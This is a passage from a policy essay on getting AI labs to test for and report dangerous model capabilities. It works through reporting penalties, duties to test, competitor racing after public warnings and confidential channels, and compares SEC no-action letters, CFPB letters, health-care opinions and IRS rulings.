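In the model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. This isn't much of an argument for letting labs keep quiet, because the advantage of voluntary disclosure in the model comes from the additional good news that firms publish, which helps buyers choose. Hospitals need the bad news, which firms suppress when disclosure is voluntary. But a law that requires labs to report test results but not to run tests could still leave hospitals with fewer warnings than its drafters expect.

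Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers expect compensation, so the firm loses no sales by disclosing a risk. If buyers can also protect themselves, the firm gains by publishing bad news, because their precautions reduce the harm it must pay for. A strictly liable Dunmore might likewise want hospitals to patch their systems.

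This assumes that the firm can pay, but the damage from a biological weapon could exceed what any lab owns. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, find that a firm may test too little when it isn't fully liable for the harm its product causes. They also find that firms can test too much.

Ding cites a later paper by Friehe and Schulte, *Mandatory vs. voluntary disclosure of product risk information* (2026), on a difficulty in evaluating a new law. If a reporting duty also changes which tests labs run, comparing reports from before and after the law will not show how much the labs had been withholding.

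There is little direct evidence on how strong these effects are, but medical devices offer a partial comparison. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some types of device and released six million reports of harm that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, find that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms reacting to information about competitors' products, and less from firms losing the ability to hide their own bad news. This is mildly reassuring, but Kao and Cunningham measured innovation rather than testing. Reports of harm also tend to arrive whether or not a device maker looks for them, which isn't true of a lab's capability findings.

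### A worked example

Suppose that before Dunmore ran its test, there was a 0.3 chance that its model had a dangerous capability (a "hazard"). A test costs $0.3 million and always finds any hazard. If Dunmore knows about a hazard and conceals it, the regulator finds out with probability 0.2 and fines it $100 million. If Dunmore never tests, the regulator discovers a hazard with probability only 0.1, because there are no test files to find, and fines it $40 million, because ignorance looks less blameworthy than concealment. As before, *r* is the penalty for reporting. These numbers are all invented.

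| What Dunmore does | Expected cost, in $ million |
|---|---|
| Skips the test | 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.2 |
| Tests and conceals any hazard | 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 100) = 6.3 |
| Tests and reports any hazard | 0.3 + (0.3 × *r*) |

Once Dunmore has found a hazard, it has already spent the $0.3 million on testing, so that money doesn't affect whether it reports. Concealment costs it $20 million on average, so by Kaplow and Shavell's rule it reports if *r* is below 20.

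Before testing, Dunmore compares the expected cost of testing and reporting any hazard with that of skipping the test. If the penalty for reporting is *r* million dollars, Dunmore tests only if 0.3 + 0.3*r* is less than 1.2, so *r* must be below 3. A $10 million penalty would be a 90% discount on the full fine, and any lab that had already found a hazard would accept it. But Dunmore would not test for one, because testing and reporting would cost it $3.3 million on average, compared with $1.2 million for skipping the test.

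In general, Dunmore tests if *r* is below a threshold, which is the expected fine for an untested hazard minus the ratio of the test's cost to the chance of a hazard. Here, the threshold is $4 million minus $1 million, or $3 million. This formula makes it easy to see how much various reforms would help.

| Change to the example | Dunmore tests if *r* is below | After finding a hazard, it reports if *r* is below |
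|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20 |
| The government pays for the test | 4 | 20 |
| The fine for concealment doubles to $200 million | 3 | 40 |
| The fine for an untested hazard rises to $100 million | 9 | 20 |
| Untested hazards carry the same fine and chance of detection as concealed ones | 19 | 20 |

Making tests free barely helps, because their cost is not the main obstacle. Doubling the fine for concealment, probably the most natural response to a scandal, does nothing to encourage testing. It only widens the range of penalties at which a lab would report a hazard but would rather not find one. The reforms that do help are those that leave a lab worse off for not knowing about a hazard.

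The regulator could instead cut *r* below 3. A lab that skips the test expects to pay $4 million for each hazard its models have, not the $20 million it could expect to pay for concealing one. A reporting penalty of just under $3 million therefore weakens its incentive to avoid creating hazards by much less than a comparison with the $20 million suggests. Getting *r* that low may be harder, because *r* includes the costs of a delayed release or a lawsuit, and the regulator may control neither.

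### Would a duty to test close the gap?

Suppose the law requires Dunmore to run the test, and the regulator discovers half of all skipped tests and imposes an $11 million fine for each, whether or not there was a hazard. This raises the expected cost of skipping by $5.5 million, to $6.7 million. Dunmore would expect to pay only $6.3 million if it tested and concealed the result, so it tests regardless of the reporting penalty. If it then finds a hazard, it reports it as long as the reporting penalty is below $20 million. The regulator can therefore set that penalty at $10 million, or even $19 million, and still receive a report.

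The duty therefore gets labs to run the tests without requiring the regulator to forgive almost everything. But with a reporting penalty of $10 million, it raises Dunmore's expected cost from $1.2 million to $3.3 million, so labs would probably lobby against it. The EU's Code of Practice already imposes a similar duty on its signatories.

Mandatory testing depends on the regulator being able to recognize a proper test. Polinsky and Shavell say that if governments could perfectly control what firms investigate, they should require disclosure too, but that regulators know too little to have that control. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must check whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A lab that has to run a set list of tests could likewise comply in full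 and learn nothing about a capability that whoever wrote the list hadn't thought of.

A lab can also run the required test badly. Suppose a weak test satisfies the duty and costs the same as a proper one, but finds only a third of hazards. Suppose also that the hazards it misses carry the same fine and chance of detection as untested ones. Dunmore then pays *r* for each hazard the test finds and an expected $4 million for each one it misses. With a proper test, it pays *r* for every hazard. The weak test is cheaper whenever *r* is above 4, so most of the gap reopens. On these terms, the threshold would be the same for any weak test, even one that found nine-tenths of hazards.

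Records of how labs test would make it harder for them to stay silent or avoid testing without being noticed. Ding suggests requiring labs to submit confidential evaluation logs to an oversight body or outside evaluator, which could then see what voluntary warnings leave out. If officials had the expertise to read the logs, they could also see how much effort went into a test.

Insurers could impose a duty to test by contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers run performance tests and red teaming on the AI systems they cover, or require customers to do so. An insurer has its own money at stake and can refuse to cover a lab whose tests look weak. For now, though, most insured losses from AI agents would fall under older policies that weren't priced for that risk, so few insurers can insist on testing.

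### What the example leaves out

Real labs run many tests that the example predicts they would skip, such as Anthropic's weapons tests on Fable and Mythos. This must be partly because labs have their own stake in safety. Their staff could be among the victims of a catastrophe, and a lab can't design good filters without knowing what its model can do. If testing let Dunmore avoid $10 million of its own losses for each hazard, Dunmore would test at any *r* below 13 rather than 3. The example is probably more accurate for the marginal test, such as another month of red teaming just before a release, than for a lab's whole testing program.

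Concern for its reputation could make a lab more or less willing to test and report. Customers may trust a lab that reports its own problems, and may punish it more harshly if a journalist exposes what it hid. But they may never learn that a lab skipped a test, and a lab that publishes frightening results might lose business to a competitor that tested less thoroughly, much as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

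Employees who might speak out make concealment riskier. If their presence raised the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.5, Dunmore would report a known hazard at any penalty below $50 million. But its decision whether to test would not change unless employees also spoke out about tests the lab had avoided, which would be harder. An employee who knows only that a manager canceled a test has much less to tell the attorney general than one who has seen a dangerous result, and the manager may have had an innocent reason, such as a deadline.

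## Does a legal promise help if the lab fears its competitors?

A lab may also stay silent because of what its competitors would learn. A public warning about a dangerous capability helps hospitals and software companies prepare for the hazard, but rival labs would also learn from it that somebody has built a model good enough to pose that hazard. If they speed up their own research in response, the lab could lose its lead, and a regulator's leniency would not restore it.

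### The Mythos Preview warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from general release and gave it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tests, which gave competitors a fairly direct account of how good the model was.

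A week later OpenAI offered vetted security workers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents this as an expansion of a program begun in February and doesn't mention Anthropic. The release of GPT-5.5 on April 23, only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Fortune, 2026), looks more like a reaction, but OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining the model, the first stage of building it, before Anthropic's announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that Google DeepMind set up a team to improve its coding models under pressure from Anthropic's recent releases, but competition from Anthropic's products would explain that even if Anthropic had issued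 no warning. No public record shows that the Mythos announcement changed a rival's schedule.

There is better evidence that labs react quickly to rumors of progress. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI recounts hearing on September 1 that someone had solved two famous mathematics problems. That day it began a large effort on the open problems in the same set, and its AI agents solved one of them four days later. OpenAI also credits a jump in its internal model's performance. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians whose work had started the rumor, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team working on the problem. The episode involved no safety warning, but it suggests that a lab can redirect its resources within days.

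### Why the leading lab has more reason to hide a finding

The Mythos announcement included test scores, so rivals didn't have to guess much. Ding instead models a warning that proves a hazard and reveals nothing else. In this model, a lab knows whether its tests produced verifiable evidence of danger, whether its research is advanced (it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up), and what burdens reporting would bring, such as outside checks. A lab with the evidence can publish a warning or stay silent.

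After a warning, defenders act, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both labs. The rival sees only whether there was a warning. It then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, and speeding up raises the chance of an accident. Knowing that the hazard is real gives the rival a reason not to rush. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the lab is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up only if it puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 60% or more.

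If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 units of value and a less advanced one loses 1, because it has less of a lead to protect. Suppose reporting is worth 4 to either lab before costs, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The advanced lab then expects to lose 1.8, so it reports only if the cost of reporting is below 2.2. The less advanced lab reports at any cost below 3.4. If both have the same evidence and a reporting cost of 3, only the less advanced lab reports.

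The 61% figure arises because the lab and its rival each anticipate what the other will do. In the example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced. If the rival never responded to warnings, both kinds of lab would report equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would gain by speeding up. If the rival always responded, so many advanced labs would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and the rival would no longer gain by it. In equilibrium, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

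### How a larger reward can raise the risk

Ding counts "compliance safe harbors" among the external rewards for reporting, along with publicity and subsidies. In the model, a promise that only lowers the legal cost of reporting has the same effect as a reward, because a lab considers only the benefit of reporting minus its cost.

Suppose a promise makes reporting worth 5 instead of 4. If the rival still sped up after 61% of warnings, both kinds of lab would report more often, but the proportional increase would be larger among advanced labs, raising their share of warnings to about 63%. Speeding up would then benefit the rival, so it does so more often, after 76% of warnings. This deters enough advanced labs from reporting to bring their share back to 60%. The promise has produced more warnings, and each is more likely to speed up the rival. An official who studied only the warnings would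 see the same mix of labs as before and could easily miss the faster race.

The table gives results for several rewards. These are calculations from invented numbers, not data about real labs.

| External reward | Labs with a dangerous finding that report it | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
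| 1.725 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel added | 32% | 8% | −0.159 |

Without any warnings, the chance of an accident is 3.6%, so all the changes are small. With public warnings only, an accident is least likely when the reward is 1.725. If the reward is above 4.2, an accident is more likely with the warnings than without them.

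In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce risk if labs get no reward for them. A lab whose only motive is to avoid an accident will warn only if it expects the defenders' work to reduce risk more than the rival's haste increases it. Once a regulator rewards warnings, a lab's decision to warn no longer implies that the warning reduces risk. The same is true if a warning mainly protects the lab's own users while a faster race endangers everyone else.

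Some reward can still be worthwhile, because a lab left to itself ignores the harm an accident would do to others. Also, without a reward, every lab in the example could stay silent, because each expects its rival to treat any lab that speaks as advanced. Ding argues that this silence is unstable, and a small reward, just over 0.25, rules it out.

A law that made labs publish every dangerous finding would do worse than any of the rewards in the table. Advanced labs could no longer stay silent, so 70% of warnings would come from them and the rival would speed up every time. With the same numbers, the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points.

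### What a confidential channel changes

A confidential channel carries reports to officials or defenders but not to competitors or the public. Ding adds one that earns the same reward as a public warning but reaches fewer defenders, so using it is worth 3.75 to a lab instead of 4. An advanced lab will use the channel if the chance of pursuit is above about 8%, because its expected loss from pursuit is then larger than the 0.25 it gives up.

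The chance that the rival chases a lab after a public warning settles at about 8%, down from 61%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. If the rival responded more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially. Only less advanced labs would still warn the public, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. Only a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel. The others warn the public and are safer doing so, because the rival can't chase them much more often without driving them into the channel too.

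Larger rewards don't undo this, as long as both routes earn the same reward. If a regulator promised leniency only for public warnings, labs would stop using the channel and pursuit would return to 61%.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

In the model, everyone believes that a reported hazard is real because the evidence can be verified. But Ding recounts that after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival who sees a warning this way has less reason to be careful and may take it as a boast.

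Anthropic could not easily prove its case in public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They instead published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic already had the evidence. They conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. Even if no competitor is watching, there is a good reason for a confidential channel, because officials who receive the details privately can check them without helping attackers.

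Some outside confirmation came within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier AI model had finished it. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten, although Anthropic had estimated that a comparable AI model from another company was six to 18 months away. So a rival could contest Anthropic's lead, as the model requires. News of an insurmountable lead would have discouraged rivals from investing.

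Ding's model includes only one rival, but Anthropic has several. ByteDance, for example, is at an early stage of training a model that could approach Mythos in size, according to OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, though the article doesn't link the project to the warning. Ding shows that the main results hold if the lab doesn't know how costly speeding up would be for its rival, but doesn't model several rivals reacting to one another.

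Secrecy may also do harm that this model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a possible disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A channel that prevents one burst of racing could make a general slowdown harder to sustain.

Ding also assumes that the confidential channel never leaks. But Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos 12 days before the official warning, from a draft blog post that Anthropic left in an unsecured data store. In Ding's example, only advanced labs use the channel, so a rival that saw a leaked report would know for certain that the sender was ahead. If one confidential report in five leaked, the rate of pursuit after a public warning would be about 28% instead of 8%. If more than about half leaked, no lab would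 use the channel.

Competitors sometimes get the information without a leak, because they are among the companies that need it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among Anthropic's launch partners because the world depends on their software, but Google also builds the Gemini models. A government coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues propose would have the same difficulty deciding whom to tell.

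Finally, the defenders have to act. At the time of the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos had found, partly because Carlini and colleagues had people check the most serious ones before passing them on. Ding's confidential reports give two-thirds as much protection as public warnings. That fraction may be too high for Dunmore's finding, which concerns hospitals in general rather than a flaw that one software company can fix. A coordinator could tell a few large suppliers and keep the finding secret, but if it told every hospital, Dunmore's competitors would probably hear about it too.

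At a reward of 3.25, however, public warnings provoke so much pursuit that replacing them entirely with a different channel would be safer even if that channel gave only about a seventh as much protection. At the reward that is safest when only public warnings are available, the channel would need to give about two-fifths as much protection to be safer.

### Which fears can a government address?

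An assurance can ease the fear of fines and, if it is a statute, of private lawsuits. It could also cover other official reactions. In June 2026, Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models. *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just released a cybersecurity model that scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test but met much less political resistance. Axios found the reason unclear and noted reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. Still, another lab's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to announce a danger loudly. An assurance might ease that fear if it bound the White House, but one from California would not help.

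Leniency does not reduce what an advanced lab loses when a rival speeds up. It can only compensate the lab for the loss, and if the warnings are public, the compensation leads to more pursuit by rivals. A promise of confidentiality is more useful against the lab's fear of competitors. A law could forbid officials and defenders from passing a report to competitors, and punish those who did. It would not prevent a lab's own accidental leaks, or stop a rival from drawing conclusions when a model that customers expected in six weeks fails to appear. Officials could make such a delay less likely by promising Dunmore an answer within two weeks, which would also give its rivals less time to catch up.

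## Do no-action letters draw out risky plans?

A no-action letter gives a firm something close to a quick official answer. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have written thousands of them, so there is a long record of what firms choose to ask about.

### How a request works

A firm that isn't sure whether its plan would break securities law writes to the SEC's staff, often through a lawyer. The instructions on the SEC's *Division of Investment Management Submission Form for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* are to name everyone involved, give all the facts needed to reach a conclusion, and explain why there may be a problem. The staff don't answer hypothetical questions. A firm that doesn't want to be named at first can give its lawyer's name instead.

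A favorable reply covers only the facts described, although the SEC tells investors that other firms in a very similar position can sometimes rely on it.

SEC staff have tended to accept applicants' facts on trust. In *SEC No-Action Letters*, Lockhart reviewed the staff's files from 1969 for a federal advisory body. The staff compared an applicant's account with the agency's own records but seldom asked for proof, apart from an occasional canceled check or doctor's certificate. Investigators verified the facts later, if at all. They treated a letter as a reason not to investigate further only after establishing that the transaction matched its description. If an applicant left out an awkward fact, the letter therefore did not cover the actual transaction.

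About half of the favorable replies took roughly a month, and a fifth took more than two months. Dunmore had six weeks until its release and could easily have run out of time. Its question might also have taken longer than most, because staff generally send the commissioners important questions that are novel or highly complex, according to the SEC's *Informal and Other Procedures*.

The request and the reply then become public under the eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, although the firm can ask for a delay of up to 120 days. If the staff refuse the delay, the firm has 30 days to withdraw its request. If it does, the staff send no answer and publish nothing, but they keep the request on file. A delay of 120 days would get Dunmore past its release date, but after that its competitors and the hospital's lawyers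 could read about the finding.

### What the promise is worth

In 1991 Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain, fired several gay employees. A New York City pension fund that owned shares in the company proposed a shareholder vote on banning such discrimination. SEC rules let companies keep proposals about "ordinary business operations" off the shareholder ballot, and in 1992 SEC staff told Cracker Barrel that they would not recommend enforcement action if it excluded this one. In the same letter, the staff abandoned their earlier view of such proposals. The fund and two other investors sued the SEC for changing a rule without public consultation.

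The plaintiffs lost because the letter was not binding. In *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a no-action letter does not bind the SEC, the company, or the courts, so the SEC did not have to consult anyone before issuing it. The pension fund could still sue Cracker Barrel, the company that had received the letter. In an earlier case, a judge had found a violation and issued an injunction against a company even though SEC staff had given it a favorable letter.

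In practice the letters protect firms better than this suggests. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, complains that many courts defer to them without analyzing the law themselves. Lockhart found that the SEC treated its staff's letters as binding, and that investigators asked fewer questions about a sale if the file contained a letter.

Asking can also hurt a firm. Lockhart mentions a criminal case in which the defendant's decision to ignore an unfavorable letter may have helped show that he broke the law willfully. Even an unfinished inquiry can influence examiners. In a 2019 speech, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce worried that unpublished staff guidance had become "secret law". According to Morgan Lewis' summary, one of her examples was examiners using draft no-action letters and notes of phone calls as guidance.

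American law generally offers little help to people who rely on mistaken official advice. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that federal insurance covered their whole wheat crop. The regulations excluded most of it, and after drought killed the wheat, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following outdated advice from Navy staff about how much he could earn. The Court ruled against him too, but left open whether such a claim could ever succeed.

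Criminal cases are the main exception. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company accused of polluting a river could argue that the government's own regulations had misled it. Some courts also limit how abruptly an agency can withdraw a letter. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued a letter in 2014 tolerating PredictIt, a small political betting market, and withdrew it in 2022 with little explanation. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), another federal appeals court held that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because it was not adequately explained.

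### Do firms ask about the hard cases?

In 1968, one SEC division was writing about 5,000 no-action letters a year. Most of them addressed whether a shareholder could sell stock acquired in a private deal without first registering it with the SEC. In Lockhart's sample of 351 replies, the staff refused about 40% of the requests. Lockhart thought that many of these sales could easily have escaped notice if nobody had asked.

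People volunteered plans that the SEC might never have discovered and often rejected, but much of the pressure to do so came from stockbrokers. The SEC had been disciplining brokers who sold unregistered stock and had warned them not to rely on a lawyer's opinion alone, so many refused to handle a doubtful sale without a no-action letter. A shareholder who didn't ask for one might not have been able to sell at all.

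Inexperience may also explain part of the refusal rate. Nearly 40% of requests came from shareholders who were not lawyers and may not have known how poor their chances were. Experienced lawyers seem to have been more selective. One of them told a legal conference that clients got letters in clear cases but "don't even ask" in those where they really needed one. This is only one lawyer's impression, and it is hard to test because there is no record of requests that were never made.

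The best recent counts concern shareholder proposals like the one at Cracker Barrel. According to *Shareholder Proposals* (2023), SEC staff reviewed 235 requests in the 2022 season and granted about 30%. In 2023 they reviewed 177, granted 46% and denied 35%, and companies withdrew the rest. *Proxy Season Highlights* (Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the staff were granting nearly 70% and the number of requests had risen sharply. Companies seem to ask more often when they expect to win, but three seasons are limited evidence, and the shareholders' proposals also changed.

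Companies also reveal very little that is secret when they request these letters. A company that wants to leave out a proposal has to notify the SEC anyway, and the shareholder who wrote the proposal already knows about it. Hundreds of such letters a year are therefore weak evidence that firms would volunteer something like Dunmore's test result.

### What happened when the SEC stopped answering

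On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop giving their views on nearly all shareholder-proposal requests for the season. The SEC (2025) cited the large amount of existing guidance and a backlog after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter saying that the staff would not object, but only if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out the proposal, and the staff would not check whether it did.

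Many observers expected companies to throw out far more proposals. Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, gives counts for the seasons on either side of the change:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Companies' letters to the SEC | 355 | 227 |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22% | 24% |

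Companies sent 128 fewer letters but excluded only 18 fewer proposals. They apparently gave up many weaker challenges, although exclusions also fell by less than letters because the staff no longer refused any.

Other counts show a steeper fall in letters. Sasfai, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Season Recap*, found 170 filings between the announcement and June 1, down from 360 in the same months a year earlier. Morrison counts each season from July, so her 2026 figure includes some letters from before the change.

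Lawyers mostly say companies held back because they feared being sued. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the threat of litigation "loomed large" for many companies. Some evidence supports this. Shareholders had brought only a handful of such lawsuits in the previous decade, according to *From No-Action to Court Action* (2026) on the same forum, while Morrison counts six in the 2026 season. A federal court ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to put a proposal about deforestation to its shareholders, though a judge allowed UnitedHealth to leave a proposal out. So the old letters, which were not binding, had probably been discouraging lawsuits.

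But the absence of one shareholder, Chris Mueller, could account for about a third of the drop in Morrison's count. Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026) note in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* that Mueller attracted 44 exclusion notices in 2025 and submitted no proposals in 2026.

Holt and colleagues also found that the share of companies' notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at one prolific individual, John Chevedden, nearly doubled. They suggest that companies were choosing to challenge shareholders with fewer resources. This would make sense if companies had previously given more weight to the staff's view of the law and now gave more weight to a shareholder's ability to sue.

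Companies also gave fewer legal grounds for exclusion, with the average per notice falling from 1.95 in 2025 to 1.54 in 2026, when they no longer had to persuade the SEC. An AI regulator that let labs certify their own safeguards, and promised not to object, might likewise learn very little from the certificates.

In August 2026 the staff stopped sending even the unchecked letters, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains. The next month the SEC proposed abolishing the shareholder-proposal rule itself. The decades-old practice had ended within nine months, and companies had no right to insist on its return. A lab deciding whether to base its reporting on a staff promise would have to consider that the promise might end while the model was still in use.

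### The lender with the changing model

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, adopted a no-action policy in 2016. It had issued one letter by the time it replaced the policy in September 2019.

That letter went to Upstart, a lender that used machine learning to judge borrowers, partly on their education and work history. Such a model could unintentionally violate lending discrimination law. In 2017 the bureau's staff told Upstart that they had no present intention of recommending action against it under that law, and Upstart agreed to share data on how its model treated different groups. According to Upstart's results, which the bureau published in 2019, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower.

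The regulator learned how a new kind of model behaved, and in return Upstart got some protection while the law was unclear. But Upstart was already selling loans openly, so the letter didn't reveal a hidden product. The company also had good news to share, so its case was a fairly easy test of whether a promise can draw out bad news.

Upstart received a second letter in 2020. In 2022 it wanted to add many new variables to its model, and the bureau said it would need time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter early so it could go ahead, and the bureau agreed. This is a bad sign for AI labs, which can release successive models weeks apart. A letter about one model's safeguards could be out of date before the staff finished the next review.

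The bureau also kept changing its policy. The 2019 version offered firmer promises and dropped the expectation that firms would share data. In 2022, under new leadership, the bureau scrapped that policy as ineffective, then published a stricter one in January 2025. A company considering an application could reasonably wonder whether the officials who granted its letter would stay long enough to honor it.

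### Foreign bribery and health care

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars American companies from bribing foreign officials. A company with a specific deal in mind can ask the Justice Department whether the deal would break this law, and the department aims to answer within 30 days of receiving all the facts. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal, which prosecutors can overturn only with evidence. The department must also keep the company's documents confidential, and in recent years its published opinions have usually left out the company's name.

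On paper, this is a much better offer than an SEC letter. Yet the department published only about 40 opinions between 1993 and 2023, and none from late 2014 to August 2020. Nearly all were favorable. These figures leave out any requests that companies withdrew, but the scheme plainly attracts few of the thousands of companies that do business abroad. Lawyers often say that their clients are afraid of drawing prosecutors' attention to a deal or can't wait for an answer. Both explanations are plausible but anecdotal.

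Health-care companies make much more use of a similar scheme. A federal law makes it a crime to pay for referrals of patients whose care the government funds, and its wording is broad enough to cast doubt on ordinary arrangements, such as a hospital offering patients free rides. Since 1997 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services has issued opinions on specific arrangements at companies' request, including some arrangements already under way. Each opinion binds the department in its dealings with the company that asked, and the published version omits the company's name. The inspector general has issued several hundred opinions, usually between 10 and 25 a year.

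| Scheme | Whom a favorable answer binds | Does the public learn the firm's name? | Answers issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letters | At most the staff | Yes, after a delay of up to 120 days | About 5,000 a year from one division in 1968 |
| CFPB no-action letters | At most the bureau | Yes | One under the 2016 policy |
| Foreign-bribery opinions | The Justice Department, unless it can rebut the presumption | Usually not | About 40 from 1993 to 2023 |
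| Health-care opinions | The health department | No, unless the firm reveals it | Several hundred since 1997 |

Some of the health-care questions were about risky plans. Pfizer asked whether it could help patients on Medicare, the government insurance program for older people, pay their share of the cost of a heart drug priced at $225,000 a year. In 2018 it had paid about $24 million to settle claims over similar help given through a charity. The inspector general replied in 2020 that the new plan would be highly suspect. Pfizer challenged that view in court and lost. The scheme had therefore led Pfizer to disclose a plan that the government strongly disliked, before carrying it out.

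It has also protected conduct that the government would not have approved. In 2006 the inspector general gave a favorable opinion to Caring Voice Coalition, a charity that used drug companies' donations to help patients pay for medicines. The charity was not supposed to let donors see how much of their money came back to them in sales. In 2017, after the charity had held the opinion for 11 years, the inspector general found that it had given at least one donor data that could be used to work this out, and rescinded the opinion. The inspector general might have found the problem much sooner by asking for regular records of what donors received.

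### Why do some schemes attract so many more requests?

The weakest promise in the table attracted the most requests, and the Justice Department's fairly strong one attracted very few, so legal strength can't fully explain the number of requests. Confidentiality doesn't explain the difference either, because the Justice Department offers that too. The schemes differ in too many ways for the counts alone to show a cause.

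I think the most plausible explanation starts with what happens to a firm that doesn't ask. A shareholder in 1968 might not find a broker willing to sell the stock. A hospital with a doubtful arrangement risks losing its income from government health programs, and its business partners may want an official opinion before they sign. A company worried about bribery can often restructure the deal, drop a suspicious middleman or rely on its own lawyers. Upstart's competitors could keep lending without a letter.

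Dunmore is closer to the last two. It doesn't need permission to release its model, and it deals with its customers without a broker. An insurer or a large customer could play that role by refusing to deal with a lab that had no official answer about its safeguards.

A more basic difficulty is that a no-action letter is useful only if the firm might be breaking a rule. SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a model with a dangerous capability, so if Dunmore asked California whether it could release its model behind filters, officials would have very little to waive. A legislature could change that by requiring adequate safeguards for dangerous models. Labs would then have a reason to ask whether their safeguards were good enough, and would have to describe the danger to get an answer.

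## Do advance tax rulings lead firms to disclose uncertain positions?

Tax law already gives companies a reason to ask for an official answer. They owe tax whether or not they ask, the rules are often unclear, and a wrong guess can cost a large company hundreds of millions of dollars. In the United States, companies planning a deal can request an advance ruling, called a private letter ruling, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but surprisingly few do.

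### How a private letter ruling works

The IRS updates its procedure every year. The current version, in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), requires applicants to name themselves, explain the business reasons for the deal and hand over the contracts. An officer who knows the facts personally must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant ones. The company's lawyer can't sign instead. Dunmore would have to find an executive willing to vouch for its account of the tests, who would then have a strong reason to include the worst result. SEC staff, by contrast, largely trusted the facts given in requests for no-action letters.

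Most requests cost $43,700, although applicants with gross income below $10 million pay less. IRS staff contact an applicant within 21 days and, if they can, say how they are likely to answer, but this informal view doesn't bind the IRS. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, reported that few applicants got a ruling in under 90 days, and that a complex or novel request could take six months to a year. The IRS rarely expedites requests, and a closing date that the company chose for itself doesn't count as a good reason. Dunmore might get an informal view before its release in six weeks, but probably not a ruling.

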